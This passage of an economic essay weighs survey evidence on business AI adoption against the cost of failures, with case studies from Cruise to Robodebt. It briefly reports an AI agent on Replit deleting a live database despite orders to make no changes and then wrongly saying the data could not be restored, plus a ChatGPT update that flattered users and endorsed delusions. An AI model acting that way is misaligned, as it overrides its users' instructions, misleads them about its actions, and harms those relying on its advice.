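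*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, gives the 2025 results for the EU. Of the firms that had considered AI without using it, 70% lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, 53% worried about privacy and data protection, and 18% said AI was not useful to them. But these firms were only 11% of the total. Another 20% used AI, and the remaining 69% had never considered it and were not asked why.

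This filter explains why so few firms called AI useless. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that only 2.1% of medium-sized firms gave that reason for not using AI, and infers that most companies see its potential. The figure cannot support that inference, because firms that see no use for AI will seldom have considered it and so are mostly filtered out.

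When researchers ask all firms what keeps them from adopting AI, the most common answer is the lack of a use for it. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by Britain's technology department (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Asked what prevented them from adopting AI, now or in the past, 71% said they had not identified a use for it and 60% said they lacked skills. Far fewer cited unclear regulation (28%), cost (23%) or ethical concerns (22%).

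Results from the United States are similar. The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that firms in the state with no plans to adopt AI most often said it did not apply to their business. The second most common reason was not knowing what it can do. In Germany, almost 90% of workplaces without AI see no way to use it, according to *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026) from IAB, a public labour research institute.

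| Survey | Who gave reasons | Leading answers | Option closest to "the results are unreliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | Firms that had considered AI but do not use it | Expertise 70%, unclear legal consequences 54%, privacy 53% | Unclear legal consequences, which include liability for damage |
| UK (DSIT), early 2025 | All firms with 5 or more employees | No identified use 71%, skills 60%, lack of tools 48% | None |
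| Canada, third quarter of 2025 | Firms with no plans to use AI | Not relevant 78%, lack of knowledge 11%, privacy and security 8% | Technology not mature enough, 7.6% |

More recent surveys rank the other reasons differently. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked UK firms what had prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months (*Artificial intelligence in UK businesses*, 2026). Among firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, cost affected 7% to 14% depending on the size of the firm, and few named regulation. In Canada, the most common limits on use were privacy or cybersecurity (13.4%) and cost (10.6%), according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on 9,251 responses. In a Eurobarometer poll of small and mid-sized EU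 companies, 48–50% cited each of cost, legal uncertainty and lack of expertise, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

### Where distrust of results could be hiding

Neither the EU questionnaire nor DSIT's lists unreliable results as an option, so a low ranking for reliability in these surveys is little evidence that firms are unconcerned about it. Some firms with this concern probably choose the legal option instead. STATEC's form gives liability for damage caused by AI as an example of "lack of clarity about the legal consequences". A firm that expects costly mistakes and would benefit from better testing therefore ticks the same box as one that cannot follow the AI Act's definitions and would benefit from better guidance. In DSIT's interviews, an architecture practice linked the two concerns when it asked who would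 be liable if an AI tool put a mistake into a building design. The 54% may therefore include firms worried about AI's mistakes, so a politician who cites it as a complaint about red tape overstates the evidence.

Canada's survey questions separate these concerns better. The 2026 survey lists regulation separately from privacy and cybersecurity, and in 2025, 7.6% of firms with no plans to use AI said it was not yet mature enough, according to Statistics Canada. In an older British Chambers of Commerce poll, described in ITPro's *83% of UK organizations have no plan to use AI*, firms also cited reliability, though less often than lack of relevance and cost. Public First's survey for Microsoft, which asked managers to rate how important each barrier was, found far more concern.

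Unreliability could also explain some of the "no use" answers. An accountant who finds that a chatbot gets one invoice in twenty wrong may conclude that AI has nothing to offer her firm. This probably explains only a minority of the answers, since the firms that DSIT interviewed more often said that they could not picture an application. One retailer, for example, found it hard to visualise what AI would do in a shop. Similarly, in Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64% of people who did not use generative AI said the main reason was that they felt no need to.

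Firms closer to adopting AI are more likely to have concerns that safety work could address. Unclear regulation was a barrier for 43% of the British firms that planned to use AI, compared with 28% of all firms. In Canada, privacy or cybersecurity limited the use of AI at 30% of businesses with 100 or more employees but only 12% of those with fewer than five. A small builder with no use for AI has no reason to worry about its security. Safety work may therefore matter little to most non-users but still affect the firms most likely to adopt AI next.

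### Why stated trust is a weak guide to use

The largest survey of public trust in AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen and use had risen.

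Many employees also used AI carelessly despite low trust in it. About two thirds of those who used it at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half had made mistakes because of it.

People can sensibly use a tool they distrust if its errors do little harm, as when it suggests a title for a presentation. They may also use it because their employer expects them to. A question about "AI" in general covers both spelling checkers and cancer diagnosis. People tend to use AI more in countries where they trust it more, but these are mostly emerging economies with younger populations, and using AI may itself make people trust it.

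Trust seems to affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it. In the Eurobarometer poll, 42% of companies already used AI or automated management tools, while 49% said they did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. Most of the firms in DSIT's interviews said doubts about trust had neither prevented nor delayed deployment. These findings weaken the claim by Canada's ministers that low trust is a binding constraint on adoption. They also suggest the claim could still be right in hiring, lending and medicine, where a mistake harms someone and a person has to answer for it.

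### Abandoned projects and the 95% claim

Surveys of non-users miss the organisations that tried AI and gave up. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed*, for which James Ryseff and colleagues interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. Most blamed their leaders for misunderstanding the problem or failing to explain it. The other causes were poor data, a preference for the newest technology over the user's needs, weak infrastructure, and problems too hard for AI to solve. Only the last is plainly a limit of the technology, though poor data also makes a system unreliable. Most interviewees were not managers, which may be why managers got so much of the blame. Ryseff and colleagues cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but they did not measure the failure rate themselves.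 Most of the projects in the study predated the spread of generative AI.

In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 respondents, S&P Global Market Intelligence, a business data company, found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives in the past year, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before putting them to use. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles. However, abandoning trials can be a sound decision. A company that runs ten cheap trials and keeps the best five may have chosen well, even though it abandoned half of them.

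The best-known number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. News reports turned it into the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. *The GenAI Divide* draws on non-random samples, consisting of interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

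The 95% is the share of organisations that did not get a custom or task-specific AI tool into successful use, and it includes many that never ran a pilot:

| | Tried or looked into it | Ran a pilot | Put it into successful use | Success among those that ran a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

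By these figures, three quarters of the organisations that piloted a custom tool failed to get it into lasting use, while four fifths of those that piloted a chatbot succeeded. The researchers also set a demanding definition of success. They looked for a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit about six months after the pilot. A tool that saved each employee two hours a week could count as a failure if nobody had linked the saved time to a financial result.

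On the causes, the NANDA researchers emphasise that most custom tools do not remember feedback or adapt to the way a company works. Their respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest barrier to wider use, followed by doubts about output quality. These ratings are better evidence than RAND's interviews that reliability is a cause, although the NANDA group builds technology meant to solve the problem it diagnoses.

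Official data from 2026 do not suggest that firms are giving up on AI in large numbers. In late 2025, slightly more than a fifth of American businesses forecast that they would be using AI six months later. The actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was about 21%, according to a government working paper summarised by TechInformed. Some firms may have stopped without this showing in the totals, but at least as many must have started as the forecasts implied. Employees may also keep using AI after an official project ends. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while only 35% of firms reported using it.

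### What people do after seeing a mistake

Experiments can isolate the effect of errors better than surveys, because the researcher decides who sees the errors. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, judging from their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People lost confidence faster in a model than in a person who made the same mistake.

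The same team later found that many more people would accept an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Together, the experiments suggest that people start out fairly willing to rely on automated advice and lose that willingness when they see it fail.

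This supports testing before release, since a fault that engineers find in the laboratory does not put off users. It also means better accuracy may not be enough, because people sometimes reject a system that already outperforms them. But the participants made one choice about an unfamiliar model, with little money at stake. People who use a chatbot every day often see it make mistakes, and most keep using it.

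### The cost of checking

One reason they go on is that they can check the answers. Checking takes time, though, and the time depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand. With AI it takes *p* minutes to produce a draft and *c* minutes to check it, and a share *e* of drafts are so bad that the employee has to do the task by hand after all. The average time saved is

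*h* − *p* − *c* − *e* × *h*

For a one-hour task with a five-minute draft, a fifteen-minute check and one bad draft in five, AI saves 60 − 5 − 15 − 12 = 28 minutes. If the check takes 45 minutes, as it might when someone has to look up every legal citation, the employee loses two minutes. A firm could find the same error rate acceptable for marketing copy but too high for court filings. If the system improves so that one draft in twenty is bad and a five-minute check is enough, the saving on the original task rises to 47 minutes. Safety work can therefore increase the gain for firms that already use AI, by reducing errors or providing independent evidence of where checking is unnecessary. The formula leaves out mistakes that the check misses, which belong in *H*.

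Most businesses that use AI check its output. In DSIT's survey, 67% of them said that people put significant input or checking into it, and another 17% reported some. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* (2026) estimated from a survey of 3,200 employees and managers that nearly 40% of the time AI saves goes on correcting and rewriting what it produces. The figure is rough, because Workday sells business software and the respondents were estimating their own time. If it is right, a gross saving of 20% on a task is a net saving of about 12%, and the gains in national income that the consultancies forecast would shrink in proportion unless they already allow for rework.

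An experiment by the AI evaluation group METR shows how quickly such results go out of date. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. They accepted less than half of the code it suggested. By early 2026, METR's follow-up pointed to a speed-up, but the new estimate was uncertain because many programmers no longer wanted to take on tasks without AI.

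### More code, fewer extra releases

Programmers adopted AI early and widely, so software is a good place to look for what limits the gains. In a 2026 study, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

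It would be easy to conclude that much of the extra code was too poor to release. The numbers don't require this. Suppose that writing code makes up a share *f* of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *f* is about 36%. If programmers spend a little over a third of their effort writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating, releases would rise by only 30% even if every line from the AI were perfect. The gap could also come from how activity is counted, since AI may split the same work into more, smaller changes.

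Unreliability could still account for part of the bottleneck, because reviewers and testers spend some of their time looking for mistakes. They would spend less if they could trust the code more or test it automatically. Telling the explanations apart would require data on how long changes wait for review, how often reviewers reject them and how many faults reach users. The downloads suggest another limit unrelated to code quality, which is demand for new software. The study is therefore good evidence that speeding up one step does little for final output while the other steps stay slow, but only weak evidence that unreliability is the cause.

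### Fast growth despite known errors

The strongest evidence for premise 3 is how fast organisations have taken up AI while everyone knew that it makes mistakes:

- In Britain, the share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to ONS.
- In Canada, the share of businesses using it to produce goods or services tripled in two years, from 6.1% to 19.2%.
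- In Germany, it rose from 26% to 37% in a single year, according to the national statistics office in Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees it reached 73%.

*Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a survey by the industry association Bitkom, puts the German share higher still, at 57%, almost three times that of two years earlier. In the United States, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The American trend is harder to read because the bureau widened its question in November 2025 from producing goods or services to "any business function", which accounts for some of the rise on earlier figures. Counting firms also understates how many people work where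 AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers.

These figures rule out the strong version of the enabler assumption, that firms will not adopt AI until someone has made it safe. They are less conclusive about the weaker version, that more safety work would have brought more adoption. AI systems became much more dependable over the same period, which may explain part of the growth.

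AI use has also spread across firms more than it has deepened within them. Only 10% of the British firms that use AI say they use it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per user rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years. Most users in the Eurobarometer poll called their use limited and experimental, and nine out of ten German companies told Bitkom that they were only at the beginning. This matters for the cost of delay because BCG expects firms to gain more than twice as much if they rebuild their work around AI. Lack of skills and old habits could explain the limited use, but so could checking, because a firm whose staff read every output cannot give AI more work than they have time to read.

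In Canada, about seven in ten businesses had no plans to use AI, and 7.6% of those, or about 5% of all businesses, said the technology was not mature enough. In the earlier example of a system with a useful life of ten years, a one-year delay for safety work breaks even if it raises lasting adoption by a ninth. Starting from 19% adoption, that is roughly two percentage points, or two in five of the businesses that called the technology immature. Winning over that many is possible but far from certain, since firms could name several reasons and may have no use for a mature system either. The calculation also assumes that safety work delays every user by a full year. Checks on a few high-risk systems would delay far fewer firms, so they would need to win over far fewer to break even.

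## Deployments withdrawn after failures

Firms that adopt AI despite its known errors may still withdraw a system after a serious failure. Testing that prevents such withdrawals increases lasting adoption even if it attracts no new users. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on how much time is lost to failures and on whether a test of reasonable length would have caught them.

### The crash that stopped Cruise

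In 2023 Cruise and Waymo ran robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in San Francisco. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Google's parent company Alphabet owned Waymo. That August, California's utilities regulator allowed both to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped for a moment, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in an appendix to a law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities regulator. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.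 The software responded to side collisions by pulling the car over out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, staff tried to play a video of the whole crash, but connection problems disrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging.

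The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites state rules on unsafe vehicles and on misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. A law firm blamed poor leadership and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false report with intent to influence its investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

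More test driving would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that such a collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over 5 million. If an event happens once every *M* miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one in *m* miles is

1 − e^(−*m*/*M*)

For Cruise this comes to between 5% and 39%. A 95% chance would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles.

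Simulation was far quicker. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions, and by 2 November it had installed a software fix on its test cars. The engineers knew what to look for only after the crash. But people hit by cars often end up on the ground, so an obvious test is whether the car moves after hitting someone. A rule that the car stays put after hitting a person would also have prevented the dragging, even with the sensor error. A test before release would therefore probably have caught the fault if it had included what happens after a collision.

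### Whether the crash closed the company

Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors almost seven months after it stopped driverless service. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives the restart date as 14 May 2024. The company never carried passengers without a driver again, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash only partly explains the withdrawal. In its announcement, GM (2024) cited an increasingly competitive market and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business. Cruise was already expensive before the crash. Its adjusted loss was $1.9 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, according to GM's annual report. Yet in June 2023 GM's chief executive was still repeating a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023). For more than a year after the pause, executives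 kept promising that the cars would soon return (Mathews, 2024).

Most likely, the crash and its handling took Cruise off the road, and GM's finances kept it from returning. The two causes are connected, because the lost year helped make the market as competitive as GM said it was. Alphabet and outside investors put $5.6 billion into Waymo about six weeks before GM gave up on Cruise. A richer or more patient owner might have kept Cruise going.

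The crash is harder to separate from the failure to disclose it. Prompt disclosure would have removed only one of the DMV's two grounds. NHTSA was already investigating Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The usual figure for the cost of the failure, more than $10 billion, is too high because GM had spent most of that before the crash. It is the total GM had invested in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). The $1.7 billion lost in 2024, a year without driverless service, is a better guide to the cost of the delay. GM also recorded charges of $0.6 billion for abandoning a purpose-built vehicle and $0.5 billion for restructuring. GM would have lost some of this money anyway if the business was never going to be profitable.

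### Waymo's growth and its own recalls

Waymo went on to open in many more cities and served 14 by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they could drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November the DMV barred its cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed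 two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Within days Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane fault.

NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier repair worked. Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had finished installing software to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

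These situations are much easier to foresee than the one Cruise failed to handle. Every learner driver has to know the rule about school buses, and a company can set up a closed lane on a test track in a day. Waymo may well have tested both, but if so, the tests did not cover enough variations. After the recall in June, a similar fault still led to a ban in November.

It would be wrong, then, to explain the contrast as one careful company and one careless one. Several differences probably mattered:

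- Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed, and had longer to develop its system.
- The faults that led to its freeway ban had caused no reported injury, and the DMV responded by restricting one type of road instead of the whole service.
- Waymo had an owner that could afford to wait.
- It was lucky, in that the Nissan could have thrown the pedestrian in front of one of its cars.

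Such crashes are so rare that a single one is weak evidence of which company was safer. Waymo's later record is better evidence. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Cruise had no record of that length to show regulators when it needed their trust.

San Francisco lost less than GM did. Passengers could switch to Waymo, so the failure that ended GM's robotaxi plans barely interrupted the city's use of robotaxis.

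### Robodebt: an average that raised false debts

People could not switch supplier in the two best-known government failures. In Australia, a royal commission reported in July 2023 on the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year, so the software spread that income evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the government claimed a debt unless the person could disprove it.

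Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits while correctly reporting no income. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would wrongly calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The automated system used simple division, not machine learning. It was dangerous because staff no longer checked each mismatch. They had handled about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the system sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

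Complaints about Robodebt became widespread within months of its online launch in 2016, but the Australian government kept relying on income averages alone until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. The royal commission, which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Robodebt was supposed to save billions, but it cost about A$565 million more than it saved. That figure excludes a further A$475 million in compensation the government agreed to pay in 2025.

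Officials would almost certainly have caught the error before release if they had taken a few hundred past cases, compared the averages with actual payslips and counted the false debts. But lawyers in the social services department had already advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Officials went ahead anyway, and more testing achieves little in an organisation that is prepared to ignore the results.

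The government continued to automate welfare, with interruptions. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. That year, officials also paused some automated penalties for job seekers because of doubts about their legality. The government remained interested in AI more generally, and more than 7,000 public servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in 2024.

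### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved machine learning, but its harshest part was an ordinary rule. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality as one risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

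The tax authority used the model to choose people for checks, but its reading of the law determined what they owed. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed this all-or-nothing approach and group investigations that treated families as fraudsters. It held ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts responsible. The government resigned the following month.

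The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total more than €1.2 billion. The full recovery programme costs several times more.

An auditor with access to the data could have compared how often the model selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with similar records. This takes weeks and would probably have revealed the discrimination. Testing the model alone would not have shown that the repayment rule was ruinous, because the software did not cause that problem, and most of the harm would have remained.

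The tax authority dropped the model in 2020. The Dutch government later set up a public register of algorithms and a unit to coordinate their supervision, but the student finance agency kept using a simple risk profile in its fraud checks until 2023. In 2024 the education minister apologised because the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background.

### Four failures of generative AI

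Failures of generative AI in 2025 were mostly smaller and shorter, and none of the four below ended an organisation's use of the technology.

The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for job seekers. The report, published in July 2025, cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment in a Robodebt case. It listed 141 references, which one person could have checked in about three working days at ten minutes each. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed. In the same week Deloitte announced that it would give Anthropic's chatbot Claude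 to more than 470,000 employees.

Commonwealth Bank, also in Australia, made its mistake in forecasting what AI would do. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that managers were answering phones to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been inadequate, and let the workers keep their jobs, while also keeping the bot. If the bank had tried the bot with all the staff still in place, it would have given up a month or two of the expected savings, with no delay to customers.

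A third failure happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service for building software by instructing an AI agent. The investor Jason Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Within days Replit separated test databases from live ones, a standard precaution that its engineers could have taken before launch. Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers, and in September investors valued the company at $3 billion.

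ChatGPT is the clearest example of a system that kept its users after a public failure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot so flattering that it endorsed users' delusions and dangerous decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI then said that the update had done well in its standard tests, but that none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favourable reactions from users in a trial. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time and 800 million by October.

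Unlike people with false debts, ChatGPT's users had reasons to stay. The service was useful to them for many other things, the company reversed the change in days, and most users had suffered no harm they could see. This supports premise 3 for products of this kind. Even a widely reported failure need not reduce adoption if the supplier can undo it quickly.

### Whether one failure slows others

A single failure could still matter if it makes other people cautious, and psychologists have found some evidence that it does. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung told participants about a mistake in allocating public benefits, made either by an algorithm or by a person. Participants were more inclined to expect a similar mistake from another algorithm in the first case than from another person in the second. People seem to treat algorithms as similar to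 one another. But the experiments measured expectations, and a manager who expects some errors may buy the system anyway.

Robotaxis provide a test outside the laboratory. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Toyota suspended its own tests on public roads in the United States. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who were afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% in a few months. The share did not rise after the crash in San Francisco. It was 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024, three months after the crash. Perhaps by then people could tell one company from another, or perhaps the survey was too coarse to pick up a change among people who lived near the cars.

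On the day the DMV suspended Cruise, San Francisco's city attorney repeated a call for the utilities regulator to reverse the unlimited expansion of all driverless taxis, not only Cruise's (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The city had earlier asked for safety requirements before any expansion. The regulator did not reverse the expansion. It briefly held up Waymo's application to expand to Los Angeles in early 2024, then approved it in March. In August 2026 it approved another large expansion (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles*, 2026).

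A scandal that brought down a Dutch government did not stop companies from using AI. In 2024, 23% of Dutch firms with at least ten employees used it, compared with 13.5% across the EU. Adoption might have been higher without the scandal, but any effect was too small to bring it below the EU average. The scandal had a clearer effect within government, which introduced new registers and supervision that also make future faulty systems easier to find.

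The evidence for spillovers is mixed. One failure can lower people's expectations of other systems, but in these cases regulators and customers mostly kept using the suppliers that had not failed. A government would need stronger evidence to defend testing on the grounds that one accident could set back a whole industry.

### What famous failures leave out

All these cases are known because they went wrong, which limits what they can prove. Suppose that 1,000 organisations introduce an AI system, 800 of them without serious testing, and 50 fail publicly. If 40 of those 50 had done no serious testing, the failure rate is 5% both for organisations that didn't test (40 of 800) and for those that did (10 of 200), so testing made no difference. A journalist who looked only at the 50 failures would see that most had not tested and could wrongly conclude that testing would have helped. Avoiding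 this mistake requires counting the systems that worked, which news stories rarely cover.

News coverage also leaves out some failures, which biases the record the other way. A firm may quietly switch off a disappointing chatbot, and people may never learn that a faulty model rejected their application. Hindsight distorts the record too, because the right test is easy to name once the fault is known.

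Medical devices are one of the few areas where researchers can count successes as well as failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum, covered 950 AI devices that American regulators had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or about 6%, and more than two fifths of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, which is better evidence for testing than any scandal but still only a correlation. Publicly traded companies also accounted for a disproportionate share of the recalls, so the type of manufacturer may explain part of the pattern.

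### Time lost and time for testing

| Failure | Time until withdrawal or correction | What followed | Plausible test | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 3 weeks after the crash; fault present for 2 years | 29 weeks until supervised driving; driverless rides never resumed | Simulated collisions with a person on the ground | 3 weeks |
| Robodebt | More than 4 years | Averaging abandoned; debts refunded or cancelled | Legal opinion; comparison with payslips | Weeks |
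| Dutch risk model | About 7 years | Model abandoned; compensation still under way | Comparison of selection rates by nationality | Weeks |
| Deloitte's report | 3 months | Corrected version; partial refund | Checking every reference | 3 working days |
| Commonwealth Bank | About 1 month | Jobs restored; bot kept | Trial with all staff still in place | 1–2 months, with no delay to the service |
| Replit | Days | Data restored; service continued | Separating test and live databases | Days |
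| ChatGPT update | 3 days | Earlier version restored | Test for flattery | Days to weeks |

The testing times are estimates, except for Cruise's three weeks. In most rows the test is much shorter than the disruption, but this comparison favours testing, because it includes only systems that failed. A company deciding before launch doesn't know whether its system is one of them. If a test takes τ weeks, a failure would cost *L* weeks, and the test has a probability *p* of preventing one, the test saves time on average when

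*p* × *L* > τ

For Cruise, counting only the 29 weeks before supervised driving resumed, *p* would have to be above 3/29, or about 10%, for a three-week investigation to save time on average. But before the crash, the engineers could not have known which investigation to run. If they had studied 20 equally plausible dangers one after another, they would have needed 60 weeks, longer than the delay the failure caused. With more computing power and staff, they could have run the simulations at the same time and finished in about three weeks. The argument that testing saves time therefore depends on doing it in parallel with other work and on having a good list of dangers.

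The threshold for justifying a test is far lower for Robodebt. The scheme ran for over 200 weeks before the government abandoned its method, so a 2% chance of preventing the failure would have justified a four-week test. The lawyers' advice had already indicated that failure was much more likely than that.

For the ChatGPT update, by contrast, a two-week test would have lost more time than it saved, even if it had been certain to find the fault, because OpenAI reversed the update within days. OpenAI's reason to test for flattery is the harm to people who acted on the chatbot's advice during those days. That harm belongs in *H*, and restoring the earlier version did not undo it.

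## When early mistakes can be repaired and when waiting pays

Premise 4 of the argument against safety work is that a country can easily repair the mistakes it makes by moving early. This is much truer of OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users, which the company withdrew within days, than of the Dutch tax authority's risk model. The Dutch state is still compensating parents years after the authority dropped that model. Whether a country should wait until it knows more also depends on this premise, since there is little point in waiting to avoid a mistake that is easy to undo.

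### What waiting is worth

Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied the idea to land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If people may later learn how much a wilderness is worth to them, preserving it has extra value, because they can still build on it later but can't undo the building once it's done. This is true even for someone who cares only about average results. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies considering an investment they could not recover, such as a specialised factory. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as the conditions for option value.

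Suppose a government can introduce an AI system now. With a probability of 0.8 the system works and brings a gain of 100. With a probability of 0.2 it fails and causes a loss of 300 that nobody can undo. On average, introducing it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

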